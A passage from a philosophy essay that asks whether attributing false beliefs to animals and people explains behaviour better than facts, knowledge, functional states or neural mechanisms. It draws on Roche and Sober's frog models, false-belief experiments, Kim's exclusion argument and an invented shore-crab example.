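Roche and Sober assume that their frogs have beliefs, leaving aside what makes a content correct, and first ask whether there is any general reason to expect some of those beliefs to be false. If every frog judges the same proposition, and a frog always does better by believing the truth about it, the fittest frog is the one that makes the fewest errors. Any remaining errors would reflect only the limits of what frogs' brains can do. But frogs might differ in which propositions they judge.

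Roche and Sober therefore compare two strategies, SAFE and RISKY. At any moment there is a fly (with probability s1), a pellet (s2) or neither (s3). Eating a fly brings a benefit b1 and eating a pellet brings a cost c, both positive. The quantities x1 to x5 are background pay-offs, and b2 is the benefit of correctly believing that nothing is there. Each cell below gives a pay-off, then the probability that the frog has that belief in that situation.

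The SAFE frog doesn't distinguish flies from pellets, and eats both:

| SAFE | Fly (s1) | Pellet (s2) | Neither (s3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes "fly or pellet" | x1 + b1; 1 | x2 − c; 1 | x3; 0 |
| Believes "neither" | x1; 0 | x2; 0 | x3 + b2; 1 |

The RISKY frog tries to distinguish them, and eats only what it believes to be a fly. It takes a fly for a pellet with probability e1 and a pellet for a fly with probability e2:

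| RISKY | Fly (s1) | Pellet (s2) | Neither (s3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes "fly" | x1 + b1; 1 − e1 | x2 − c; e2 | x3; 0 |
| Believes "pellet" | x1; e1 | x2; 1 − e2 | x3; 0 |
| Believes "neither" | x4; 0 | x5; 0 | x3 + b2; 1 |

To find a strategy's expected pay-off, we multiply each pay-off by its probability, add up each column, and weight the columns by s1, s2 and s3:

- SAFE: s1(x1 + b1) + s2(x2 − c) + s3(x3 + b2)
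- RISKY: s1[x1 + b1(1 − e1)] + s2[x2 − c·e2] + s3(x3 + b2)

The last terms are identical. When there is a fly, RISKY does worse by b1·e1, because it sometimes turns down a meal. When there is a pellet, RISKY does better by c(1 − e2), because it sometimes avoids one. RISKY therefore has the higher expected pay-off exactly when

c·s2·(1 − e2) > b1·s1·e1.

The left side is the harm RISKY avoids, and the right side is the food it misses. In Roche and Sober's numerical example, s1 = 1/8, s2 = 5/8, c = 80 and b1 = 2. If both error rates are 0.9, the left side is 80 × 5/8 × 0.1 = 5 and the right side is 2 × 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.225. RISKY does better even though it is wrong about nine out of ten flies and nine out of ten pellets. With the same s1, s2, c and b1, it does better at any shared error rate below 200/201.

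However, this advantage depends on what the SAFE frog does with its belief. Imagine a third frog, which forms the same two beliefs as SAFE but never eats anything it believes to be a fly or a pellet. It is never wrong either. RISKY does better than this frog only if the flies it eats are worth more than the pellets cost it:

b1·s1·(1 − e1) > c·s2·e2.

At an error rate of 0.9, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 45, so the frog that refuses everything does far better. If RISKY's two error rates are equal, it does better than this frog only when they are below 1/201. Roche and Sober mention that the condition would be different if the never-wrong frog didn't eat, but say the lesson would be the same. That is true of their main point, that a frog can gain by drawing distinctions even if this leads it into error. For example, RISKY does better than both never-wrong frogs if flies and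 pellets are equally common, b1 equals c, and both error rates are 0.1.

It isn't true of the frog that is nearly always wrong. Multiplying the two conditions together shows that RISKY can do better than both never-wrong frogs only if e1 + e2 is less than one, which means that RISKY must be more likely to believe "pellet" when there is a pellet than when there is a fly. Roche and Sober list this among three conditions that are jointly enough for RISKY to do better than SAFE, and show that it isn't necessary for doing better than SAFE alone.

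The high error rates also make the labels doubtful. With an error rate of 0.9, the state labelled "believes 'fly'" occurs on 10% of the occasions when there is a fly and on 57.5% of all occasions, so the state is less likely when there is a fly. If content is positive correlation, as in the theory that Sober and colleagues discuss, this state can't mean "fly", because it is positively correlated with pellets instead. A theory like Millikan's could keep the label "fly" or "food", because this state makes the frog eat. Roche and Sober allow that a frog may need error rates below one half to count as following RISKY.

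### Scoring hypotheses about content

Even if many animals have false beliefs, we still need evidence about what a particular frog believes. Here Roche and Sober turn to the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a statistical method for estimating how well a model will predict new data after we have fitted it to old data. In the form that they use, a model's score is

log-likelihood − k.

The number k counts the model's adjustable parameters. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data when those parameters are set to the values that fit best. A higher score is better. A model with more parameters can usually fit the observed data more closely, but it may be fitting accidents that won't recur.

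Roche and Sober illustrate this with fifteen data points on a graph. A curve with fifteen parameters can pass through every point, so it gives the data a probability of one and scores 0 − 15 = −15. A straight line that allows for some scatter has three parameters. If it gives the data a probability of 2/3, it scores −0.405 − 3 = −3.405. We should expect the line to predict new points better than the curve does, even though it misses most of the original fifteen.

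They apply the same reasoning to models of what causes the frog's neural state. On the "flies only" model, flies make the state more likely and pellets don't, so the state is false when it occurs in response to a pellet. On the "flies or pellets" model, flies and pellets raise its probability by the same amount, and the state is also true when it occurs in response to a pellet. These two models each have one adjustable parameter, so the one that fits better will score higher. A third model has two, so flies and pellets can raise the probability by different amounts.

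Suppose that an experimenter shows each of two frogs twenty flies, twenty pellets and twenty empty scenes, one at a time. The first frog goes into the state for 18 flies, 4 pellets and 2 empty scenes. The second does so for 18 flies, 18 pellets and 2 empty scenes. The models score as follows:

| Model | Parameters | First frog | Second frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies only | 1 | −24.4 | −35.2 |
| Flies or pellets | 1 | −35.0 | −20.5 |
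| Flies and pellets, by different amounts | 2 | −25.0 | −21.5 |

On the best model of the first frog, its state was false the four times it responded to pellets. The evidence can therefore favour a content that can be false over one that covers every trigger, without any appeal to evolution. Roche and Sober contrast this with Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which in its simplest form is to interpret people as believing as many truths as possible. But the philosophers' standard example, a frog that can't tell flies from pellets, is like the second frog, for which the evidence favours the wide content. Even with the wide content, the state was false the two times it occurred when nothing was there.

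The scores estimate predictive accuracy, and the model that predicts best need not be the true one. If the experimenter ran ten times as many trials with the first frog and saw the same proportions, the two-parameter model would score higher, at −232.1 against −235.1 for "flies only". But the extra trials presumably would not have changed the frog's belief. Roche and Sober say they are interested in how well claims about meaning predict, not in whether those claims are true.

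Roche and Sober treat the distality problem in the same way. Suppose ten retinal states can each trigger the neural state, and each raises its probability by a different amount. A model with all ten has ten parameters. If it gives the data a probability of 9/10, it scores −0.105 − 10 = −10.105. If the "flies only" model gives the data a probability of 1/10, it scores −2.303 − 1 = −3.303, which is much better. Roche and Sober chose these probabilities for illustration and did not measure them in any frog.

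The result also depends on the ten retinal states having ten different effects. In a footnote, Roche and Sober consider a model on which all ten states raise the probability by the same amount. This model has only one parameter, and with the same fit it scores −1.105, better than the fly model. They reply that different retinal states often have significantly different effects, which is suggested by the fact that we see an object's size and shape as constant. The reply is plausible, but it makes the answer depend on facts about the frog's visual system that someone would have to discover.

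### Whether the causal models do all the predicting

Roche and Sober use two principles to link causes to contents. Under the first, a neural state n means P if and only if P is a positive causal factor for n, meaning that P makes n more likely when we hold other causes fixed. They infer that the hypothesis "n means P" has the same AIC score as "P causes n".

Both arguments work without attributing content to the frog's states, which strongly supports the redundancy argument. If we delete "the frog's state means that there is a fly" and keep "flies cause the frog's state", we lose no predictions, because they all came from the second statement. If we replace "believes 'fly'" with "is in state A" and "believes 'pellet'" with "is in state B" in the pay-off tables, every pay-off and every inequality stays the same. The only fact about the states that we need for the calculation is that a frog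 in state A eats and a frog in state B doesn't. Roche and Sober assumed that the frogs have beliefs, so neither argument could have shown that they do.

One reply is that meaning that there is a fly and having flies as a cause may be the same property, as being water and being H2O are. If so, it makes no sense to ask which of the two is predictive. The identity would protect the attribution from the charge of being false or idle, but the attribution would then add nothing to the functional facts. The first linking principle is also a weak basis for such an identity. Retinal images make the state more likely too, so the principle appears to give the state a second content. Roche and Sober do not claim that the principle is an adequate theory of content, but they hope that what they learn from it will apply to better theories.

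A better theory might make content depend on how the frog uses the state as well as on what causes it. "The state means 'fly'" would then imply more than "flies cause the state", and the two hypotheses could score differently. But what a state does and what natural selection preserved it for are functional facts too. A defender of redundancy could add them to the causal model and again leave out the word "means".

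*Darwin and Disjunction* instead answers Fodor with foraging theory, the study of how animals find and choose food. Fodor had claimed that if natural selection favoured a state for representing flies, it equally favoured the state for representing anything that always coincides with flies. The reply is that a state counts as solving a problem the animal faces under some descriptions but not others, and that foraging theory needs the descriptions under which it does to make its generalisations. This is a good reason to prefer "food" to "small dark thing" when we explain why frogs snap. It doesn't yet show that we need "the frog believes that there is food" as well as "the frog's snapping gets it food".

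Papineau makes a more promising suggestion. He agrees that if we only wanted to explain an animal's bodily movements, we could treat its brain states as "internal components in a structure of causal pushes and pulls" and ignore what they represent. But he thinks we need content to explain why actions succeed. For example, a man believes there are lobsters in a bay and puts his traps there. The belief explains where he puts the traps, and its truth explains why he catches lobsters.

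If a content can't be false, its truth can't explain why behavior succeeds in some cases and fails in others. If a frog's state means "that's a fly or a pellet", it is true both when the frog gets a meal and when it gets a pellet, so its truth can't explain the difference. If the state means "that's a fly", it is true only when the frog gets a meal.

The defender of redundancy can answer that the frog got a meal because it snapped and a fly was there, which mentions neither belief nor truth. This answer is enough for a single state in a single kind of animal, but it is less satisfactory for the fisherman. He succeeds when his beliefs about lobsters, tides, prices and the depth of the water are true, and he tends to fail when they are false. The generalisation "People tend to get what they want when the beliefs they act on are true" covers all these cases and many that nobody has yet considered.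 Without the word "true", we would need a separate clause for each belief, stating what the world has to be like for actions based on it to succeed, and those clauses would amount to a list of the beliefs' contents. The generalisation would be useless if all beliefs had contents that cannot be false, because truth would then never distinguish success from failure. It can still include some beliefs that are never false, such as the belief that 17 is prime, provided that other beliefs are sometimes false.

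## When the fact explains the action as well as the belief does

"She took an umbrella because it was raining" is a good explanation that mentions no belief. If it is as good as "because she believed that it was raining", then we could leave out true beliefs in general, not only beliefs that cannot be false, which is a stronger conclusion than the redundancy argument requires. Philosophers have long compared the two kinds of explanation in debates about reasons for action.

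### Facts and beliefs as reasons

In Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* (1979), a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in a bottle is gin. It is petrol. Williams found it odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it. But if he does drink it, his belief explains why, and he is acting rationally relative to that belief. Williams added that the difference between a true and a false belief cannot alter the form of the explanation. This suggests an argument:

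1. When the bottle holds petrol, the man drinks because he believes that it holds gin.
2. Whether his belief is true makes no difference to the form of the explanation.
3. So when the bottle does hold gin, he also drinks because he believes that it does.

The gin can still be part of the explanation. Donald Davidson went further, in a remark that Edgar Phillips discusses in *From the agent's point of view* (2021). If you step on my toes and I step on yours in return, what you did explains what I did only if I believe that you did it. But my belief explains my action even if it is false and the person who stepped on my foot was a small child I hadn't noticed.

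Jonathan Dancy and others reply that people seldom act for reasons that concern their own minds. In *Reasons and the ambiguity of ‘belief’*, Alvarez (2008) imagines giving her cousin money because he says he needs it for his rent, then finding out that he wanted it for a plasma television. She discovers that something false moved her to give him the money. Since it was true all along that she *believed* he needed it, what moved her must have been that he needed it, which was false.

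According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Dancy argues that a reason for which someone acts must be the sort of thing that could be a good reason for acting. The fact that it is raining can count in favour of taking an umbrella, but a mental state is not a fact, so it cannot count in favour of anything. Only a minority of philosophers now hold that the reasons for which we act are mental states, according to the same entry.

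In some exceptional cases, a person's reason for acting is that they have a certain belief. Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, describes a woman who calls the police because she believes that someone is constantly following her. Her reason is that someone is following her. A man with the same belief might go to a doctor because he suspects that he is paranoid, in which case his reason is that he believes he is being followed.

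Philosophers who take this view disagree about cases where the agent is mistaken. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes, falsely, that she has been unfaithful. Dancy thinks an explanation of an action can cite something false, such as Desdemona's infidelity. Alvarez thinks nothing false can explain anything. On her account, the supposed infidelity moves Othello but is only an apparent reason, and the fact that he believed in it explains the murder. When the agent is right, we can cite either the fact or the belief.

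Alvarez also explains why we often leave the belief out. Saying that a woman left "because she believed that the concert had finished" suggests that it hadn't, or that the speaker isn't sure. A speaker who knows it had finished will prefer "because the concert had finished". We prefer the shorter explanation because it avoids a misleading suggestion, so our preference isn't evidence that the belief played no part in her leaving.

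Hornsby argues that explaining an action by a fact requires more of the agent's mind than explaining it by a belief. In her example, Edmund keeps to the edge of a frozen pond because a normally reliable friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is, and just wants to keep him away from the middle. By chance, the ice there is thin. Edmund acts on a true and justified belief, but the thinness of the ice doesn't explain why he keeps to the edge. Hornsby says it would explain this only if he knew that the ice was thin.

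The knowledge requirement is contentious. The encyclopedia cites Dustin Locke's objection, in which a man driving through countryside full of barn façades happens to see the one real barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, yet he may well drive towards it because it is one. Alvarez leaves the requirement open, but holds that a fact can move someone only if she believes it or is otherwise aware of it. Freitag gives belief a larger role. In *Reasons and 'because'* (2024), he argues that someone who gives her reason by saying "because it's raining" is expressing her belief rather than describing the weather, and he concludes that reasons are mental states.

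This debate therefore gives little support to the view that belief attributions are redundant. That view needs the bare fact that it was raining to explain her action without the belief. But "She took an umbrella because it was raining" is true only if she had in some way become aware of the rain.

### Why psychologists test for false beliefs

Fact and belief also competed as explanations in research on whether animals attribute mental states. In *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* (1978), David Premack and Guy Woodruff showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, films of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of his reach. They then offered her photographs, and she usually chose the one that showed a solution. They suggested that she understood what the man wanted and knew.

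Daniel Dennett and other philosophers pointed out in commentaries that Sarah might have ignored the man's mind. If a stick will reach the bananas, and the man believes that it will, Sarah can choose the right photograph by working out what would reach the bananas. An observer who assumes that other people believe all the relevant facts and nothing false will make the same predictions as an observer who considers only the facts. The commentators therefore asked for tests in which someone acts on a belief that the observer knows to be false.

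Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised such a test for children in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983). An experimenter acts out a story:

1. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard (X) and goes out.
2. While he is away, his mother uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a different cupboard (Y).
3. Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look.

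The third row of the table gives the two predictions for this story. The other rows are variations on it.

| What happens | Prediction from where the chocolate is | Prediction from what the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| The chocolate stays in X | Maxi looks in X | Maxi looks in X |
| His mother moves it to Y while he watches | Maxi looks in Y | Maxi looks in Y |
| His mother moves it to Y while he is out | Maxi looks in Y | Maxi looks in X |
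| It is in Y, and a visitor who has never seen it wants some | The visitor looks in Y | The visitor may look in either |

Wimmer and Perner told each child two stories of this kind. None of the three-year-olds answered correctly both times, while 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did.

Children can pass the false-belief task without understanding much about falsity. In *awareness of belief*, Butterfill distinguishes between appreciating that people have different beliefs and understanding what it is for a belief to be false. To predict that Maxi will look in X, a child has to keep track of where Maxi last saw the chocolate, but needn't think of his belief as a mistake.

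The test is meant to reveal what the child can do, but the story also bears on what explains Maxi's search. When he comes home, he can't tell whether his mother has moved the chocolate, and everything that has happened to him is the same in the first row as in the third. So whatever sends him to X when the chocolate has gone should also send him there when it hasn't. This supports the second step of the argument from Williams's example. It also shows that the two columns can match without explaining the search equally well. In the first row, the prediction from the chocolate's position is right only because nobody has moved it.

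The visitor in the last row has no false belief about the chocolate, yet the predictions still differ. An observer could get this row and the first two right by tracking who knows what, without attributing a false belief.

### Explaining behaviour by knowledge

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue in *Knowledge before Belief* (2021) that people and other primates keep track of knowledge in this way, and that this ability is more basic than attributing beliefs. Their evidence includes an experiment with rhesus monkeys. An experimenter watched a toy lemon go into one of two boxes, and the monkeys looked longer if she then reached into the other box. If the lemon changed boxes while she couldn't see it, they looked about equally long whichever box she reached into. The monkeys should have expected her to reach into the new box if they were predicting from where the lemon actually was, and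 into the old one if they were attributing a false belief to her. They seemed to expect neither, as if they took her not to know where the lemon was.

Phillips and colleagues also stress that we can credit others with knowledge that we lack. If a woman has looked inside a box and we haven't, we can judge that she knows what is in it, and we may learn what it is from what she does next. We can't replace that judgement with the fact about what is in the box, because we don't know that fact.

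But Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs, although other laboratories have had mixed results with such methods. If the early findings are sound, children may not attribute knowledge before they attribute belief. The monkeys might also be using something simpler than a notion of knowledge, such as a record of what the experimenter has seen. And the order in which observers acquire two ways of predicting behaviour doesn't determine which one explains it better.

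Timothy Williamson has argued that knowledge sometimes explains an action better than true belief does. In his example, which McGlynn (2008) sets out, a burglar ransacks a house all night, although the risk of being caught grows the longer he stays. Saying that he knew there was a diamond in the house explains this better than saying only that he truly believed it. He might have believed it because someone told him there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer in the study. In that case he would probably have looked under the bed and gone home.

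For example, suppose that 100 burglars truly believe there is a diamond in the house they are robbing, but only 70 of them know it, while the other 30 are relying on a false tip about the bed. If 63 of the 70 search all night, but only 3 of the 30 do, the probability of an all-night search is 90% given knowledge and 66% given true belief.

The blog post *reply to holmen on williamson* (2009) objects by describing a duplicate of the burglar who has the same conviction but lacks knowledge, because a wildly improbable quantum event has made his belief false. The duplicate behaves in the same way, so the conviction seems to explain the behavior. The invented numbers allow a similar reply. Of the 30 burglars with the false tip, 27 give up because they also believe that the diamond is under the bed and don't find it there. Once we mention that belief, we don't need to mention their lack of knowledge.

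Edgar Phillips develops the objection by asking how specific a good explanation should be. If a car breaks a woman's leg, "a car hit her" is a better explanation than "a 2007 Peugeot 206 hit her", because any other car would have done the same damage. Similarly, if someone would have acted the same way with a mere belief, an explanation that cites her knowledge is too specific. Phillips doesn't regard this argument as decisive, and the burglar example shows why it may not be. Whether the burglar would have searched all night with a mere belief that the diamond was there depends on how that belief would have fallen short of knowledge. He would have kept searching if the owner had taken the diamond away that afternoon, but not if his belief had rested on the tip about the bed.

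If Williamson is right, the burglar case is a counterexample to the first premise of the redundancy argument. Nobody can know that there is a diamond in a house unless there is one, yet the burglar's knowledge explains more than the diamond's presence does, because the diamond was also there for the burglars who left early. If his critics are right, the burglar's beliefs explain the search, and the premise survives this example because those beliefs could have been false. On either view, the diamond's presence explains the search less well than the burglar's knowledge or beliefs do.

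### Which beliefs people mention

Even if beliefs explain actions, most of a person's beliefs are not worth mentioning. A woman who empties her fruit basket in search of her keys believes that she owns a fruit basket, but we would say that she thinks her keys may be in it. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose which beliefs to mention. They showed 41 adults in the United States animations of a player who opens boxes to find keys, which unlock doors on the way to a treasure chest. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 18 in the design but 21 in the description of the procedure. After each scenario, participants ranked three statements by how likely they would be to use them to describe what the player believed. The instructions did not mention explanation.

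The researchers compared these rankings with a computer model that scored each statement on three factors:

- **Accuracy** is the probability that the statement is true, given the player's moves and what an onlooker can see.
- **Informativity** is how much the statement would tell a listener who can see the scene but has not drawn any conclusions from the player's moves.
- **Causal relevance** is how far the belief made a difference to the moves.

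To measure causal relevance, the model changes the player's beliefs and leaves the past alone. Let *Nec* be the probability that the player would have moved differently without the belief, *Suf* the probability that the player would make the observed moves with it, and *N* the probability, before those moves, that the player had it. The score is

[(1 − N) × Nec]^a × [N × Suf]^b,

where *a* and *b* are weights fitted to the participants' rankings. For example, the belief that there is a blue key in box 1 scores well as an explanation of why a player who needs a blue key walks to box 1.

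| Factors in the model | Correlation with people's rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

Causal relevance was the best single predictor, and adding the other factors hardly improved the fit. Participants' rankings matched each other more closely than they matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.94 between two halves of the group. Ying and colleagues caution that many of their scenarios do not clearly separate causal relevance from the combination of accuracy and informativity. The two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.81.

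The formula gives a score of zero to any belief that was certain to be present. If a player has just seen that box 2 is empty, *N* is one, so 1 − *N* is zero and the whole score is zero, even if the player would have gone to box 2 without that belief. The gull's supposed belief that released clams fall, which it never lacks, would also score zero. That may be why it seems pointless to mention such a belief. But the belief can still make a large difference to what the animal does.

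Participants in the experiment ranked only statements about the player's beliefs or knowledge. They could not choose a plain statement of fact, such as "there is a key in box 1", and they often had no such fact to cite because they couldn't see into the unopened boxes. The model also assumes that the player's beliefs guide the moves. The results therefore show which beliefs people mention once they are talking about beliefs, but not whether they could have explained the moves without mentioning beliefs at all.

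### Two people in the same rain

Suppose Priya and Tom leave the same office in the rain. Both own umbrellas and want to stay dry. Priya has seen the wet street from her window, and she takes her umbrella. Tom has spent the afternoon in a basement archive, and he leaves his behind. The rain is a reason for both of them to take an umbrella, since, as Hornsby observes, a fact can be a reason for someone to act even if she is unaware of it. But the rain is the same for both, so it alone can't explain why Priya took an umbrella and Tom didn't. As with Ruth and Dinah in the arithmetic class, neither of them has a false belief.

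The next day is dry, but a window cleaner's hose sends water down Priya's window, and she takes her umbrella again. If we write U for her taking the umbrella, B for her believing that it is raining and R for rain, then

P(U | B and R) = P(U | B and not R).

Once we know what Priya believes, knowing whether it is raining doesn't help us predict whether she will reach for the umbrella. But even when we know that it is raining, our prediction still depends heavily on whether she believes it.

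The equation covers only the moment she picks up the umbrella. When she steps outside, the weather matters again, because on a dry day she will see her mistake and put the umbrella away. The burglar's search takes all night, so he has many more chances to discover if he is wrong. The facts his belief rests on can therefore affect how long he searches, even if they don't affect whether he breaks in.

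We can explain the difference between Priya and Tom without mentioning belief by saying that light from the wet street reached her eyes and not his. This competes with the belief explanation better than the rain does, because it differs between them, but it is no longer a fact about the weather. To explain why she took the umbrella, we must also say what seeing the street changed inside her and how that change led her to reach for the umbrella.

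## When the mechanism explains the behaviour as well as the belief does

Suppose a neuroscientist traced everything that happened inside Priya, from the image of the wet street on her retina to the nerve signals that moved her hand to the umbrella. Rain couldn't explain why she took her umbrella on the day the window cleaner's hose wet the street, because there was no rain. The neuroscientist's account fits both days equally well without mentioning belief.

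### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that an account of this kind leaves a separate mental cause with nothing to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates the issue with Jennie, who eats a peach. Many philosophers hold that her eating has a mental cause, which depends on the physical cause in her brain but is distinct from it. Kim's argument against them is, in outline:

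1. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
2. No event has more than one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined, as a death is when two bullets strike at once and either would have killed.
3. Jennie's eating is not overdetermined.
4. So either her belief is the same thing as the physical cause, or it does not cause her to eat.

In 1991 Kim stated the second step for explanations too, claiming that an event has at most one complete and independent causal explanation. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes this version and objects that he never precisely defines overdetermination. The principle's scope also depends on what "independent" means. "The flock turned left" and "each bird turned left" can both explain why a photographer missed her shot. These explanations don't compete, because the flock's turning consists in the birds' turning. A belief might be related to events in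 the brain in the same way.

Exclusion supports the redundancy argument less than one might expect. Like any appeal to the mechanism, it counts against false beliefs as much as true ones. It also applies to functional facts, since "a state that gathers signs of rain" is not a description from physics. If the firing of neurons leaves nothing for a belief to cause, it leaves nothing for that functional state to cause either, yet the redundancy argument relies on functional facts to replace the belief. Kim's own solution was that a functional state has the causal powers of whatever physical state plays the role on a given occasion. He thought that beliefs could be reduced in this way, so on his solution they keep their causal powers too.

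### What a representation has to do

An inner state can cause behaviour without doing so *as a representation*. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, asks what else it must do to count as one. A structure that only absorbs a chemical is a sponge, even if a biologist calls it a pump. If a doctor called viruses and bacteria "representations", it would be true that his representations explain most illnesses, but the word would add nothing to his theory. Ramsey calls the task of saying what a state does as a representation the job description challenge, and showing that a state functions as "a mere causal relay" does not meet it.

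Explaining how a state serves as a representation is a different task from explaining where its content comes from. A compass needle has its content because its position depends on magnetic north. Someone could understand this dependence without knowing that travellers use compasses to find their way. The needle serves as a representation because a traveller consults it, but no one inside the head consults a brain state. Ramsey thinks some theories solve this problem, chiefly those that treat thinking as computation with symbols. In many of these theories, inner states work like the lines on a map.

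Ramsey sets aside the questions of whether we can describe a system as having beliefs and whether we have to, because both answers are trivial. We can describe anything that way, even a rock. We never strictly have to, because a purely physical description is always available in principle. So the existence of the neuroscientist's account doesn't by itself make Priya's belief redundant. Ramsey's main question is whether something in that account works in a way that we would recognise as representing.

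He thinks mere detectors fail this test. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a later chapter of the same book, he argues that they are not a useful kind of representation for cognitive science to posit. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* summarises the notion Ramsey rejects as the view that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. By this standard, Venus flytraps, the fly-detecting cells of frogs and the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex all contain representations. But a gun's firing pin also moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Akagi defends the notion by restricting it to systems that we construe as organisms. This excludes the gun but doesn't explain what the frog's cell does that the firing pin doesn't.

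*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* uses accuracy to distinguish representations from information. Typically, every link between a stimulus and an animal's response carries information about the surroundings, and information in this sense cannot be inaccurate, whereas a representation stands in for something else and can be inaccurate. Ramsey agrees that our ordinary idea of representing includes the possibility of misrepresenting. But the possibility of error can't be enough to make something a representation, because a worn firing pin is still only a relay even though it may slip forward when nobody has touched the trigger.

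The same two complaints appear in a debate about whether the immune system really remembers infections. Some people deny that it does, because it doesn't make the errors typical of human memory and because we can describe it in causal terms alone. Colaço (2025) challenges both arguments in *On Consistently Assessing Alleged Mnemonic Systems*. The second looks especially weak, because we could presumably also give a complete causal description of a person remembering her wedding.

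### Ten signs and ten behaviours

To see what the main replies to Ramsey and Kim can show when an animal makes no mistakes, imagine a shore crab with an inner state, S, that occurs when, and only when, the sea covers its rock. The crab detects the sea by ten signs, including pressure, cold and salt. When S occurs, it does ten things that it rarely does on a dry rock, such as leaving its crevice, feeding and looking for a mate. Does it explain anything more to say that the crab believes the tide is in?

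One reason to posit S is that it can reduce the number of links needed between signs and behaviours. Connecting each of ten signs directly to each of ten behaviours takes 10 × 10 = 100 links. If all the signs lead to S, and S leads to all the behaviours, 10 + 10 = 20 links are enough. An eleventh sign would need ten more direct links, but only one link to S. In general, *m* signs and *n* behaviours need *mn* direct links, or *m* + *n* links through an intervening state such as S. It saves links only if there are at least two of each and at least three of one. For a frog that only snaps at one kind of moving speck, it would increase the number of links from one to two.

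Economy alone doesn't prove that the crab is built this way, but the two arrangements predict different behaviour. Suppose an experimenter leaves the crab under the sea and blocks all the signs except one. Let *a* be the probability that the remaining sign turns S on, and *b* the amount by which S raises the probability of some behaviour. If the sign works only through S, it raises the probability of that behaviour by

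*a* × *b*.

If *a* is 0.6 for cold and 0.3 for salt, cold should therefore have twice the effect of salt on all ten behaviours. With a hundred separate links, the strengths could all be unrelated, so this pattern would be a surprising coincidence. The experimenter can find it without deceiving the crab, because the tide is in throughout and the only possible failure is that S does not occur.

So we can have evidence for an intervening state that is never in error before we have evidence for its content. The psychologist Neal Miller used the same reasoning about thirst in 1959. Rats become thirsty if they go without water, eat dry food or receive an injection of salt solution. Thirst makes them press a bar for water more often, drink more, and tolerate more bitter quinine in their water. Treating thirst as an intervening state reduces the nine links between these causes and effects to six,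 even though a rat's thirst isn't true or false.

Ward (2026) holds that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be decoupled from particular behaviours. S meets this further condition better than a state that only makes a frog snap, since the crab may feed on one tide and look for a mate on another. But thirst meets it too, so the condition can't be used to decide whether S is a belief. According to *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of the journal Studia Semiotyczne on whether beliefs are real, the philosopher Amir Horowitz holds that the states we call beliefs are real and cause behaviour but have no content. The count of links doesn't rule this out.

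### Patterns that a physicist would miss

Daniel Dennett defends belief attributions without needing to find a state like S. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He imagines Martians who can predict everything a stockbroker does from physics alone, down to the vibrations of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. The stockbroker could have placed the same order by letter or in different words, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern.

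In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black and white dots arranged in alternating blocks, with some dots changed at random. If only a few have changed, we can describe the picture as "alternating blocks, except for these dots", which is much shorter than a list of 900 colours. A pattern can therefore be real despite exceptions. The description is shortest when no dot has changed, though, so on this view an error-free regularity is as real as a pattern can be.

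The crab behaves in a pattern that a list of its molecules would obscure. "When S occurs, it does these ten things" captures this pattern about as briefly as "it believes that the tide is in", so the stance has an advantage over the Martians' physics but not over a good functional description.

Attributing beliefs would explain more if the crab's behaviour depended on many states at once. Ten inner states, each on or off, have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and a functional description might have to list a response for each. An interpreter could replace that list with the principle that the crab does whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. The interpreter would need to know the content of each state to use this principle, but none of the contents would have to be false.

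However, if all the crab's beliefs were like S, each would occur exactly when its content was true. We could then consult the facts instead of the beliefs, and shorten the principle to "it does whatever will get it what it wants". We need the beliefs again if the crab can miss a fact, as Tom missed the rain, for example by failing to notice a gull on the rock.

### What makes a difference to the crab

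Other replies to Kim start from the idea that the physical details may be too specific to explain behaviour well. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at red things, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but its being red explains the peck better, because the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red. Yablo says that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what mattered and leave out what didn't. In the same way, if many firing patterns could each have put the crab into S and brought it out of its crevice, S is more proportional to the crab's coming out than the pattern that occurred.

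Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit hold that a higher-level state can help explain an effect even if the physical cause is enough to produce it. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, particular molecules break it, but the boiling ensured that some molecules or other would have enough energy to do so. They say that the boiling "programs for" the cause, and they call this a program explanation. Similarly, S ensures that some pattern of firing will move the crab's legs.

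Neither reply depends on whether S has ever occurred when the tide was out. But both compare S, a functional state, with its physical details, so they show only that a functional explanation can be better than a physical one. To defend the belief attribution in the same way, we would need to show that "believes that the tide is in" is more proportional than "is in S", and nothing about this simple crab suggests that it is.

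James Woodward's account of causes tells us how to compare S with the tide. As Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, explains it, a belief causes an action if manipulating the belief would have changed or prevented the action. Suppose an experimenter can turn S on and off by stimulating a nerve:

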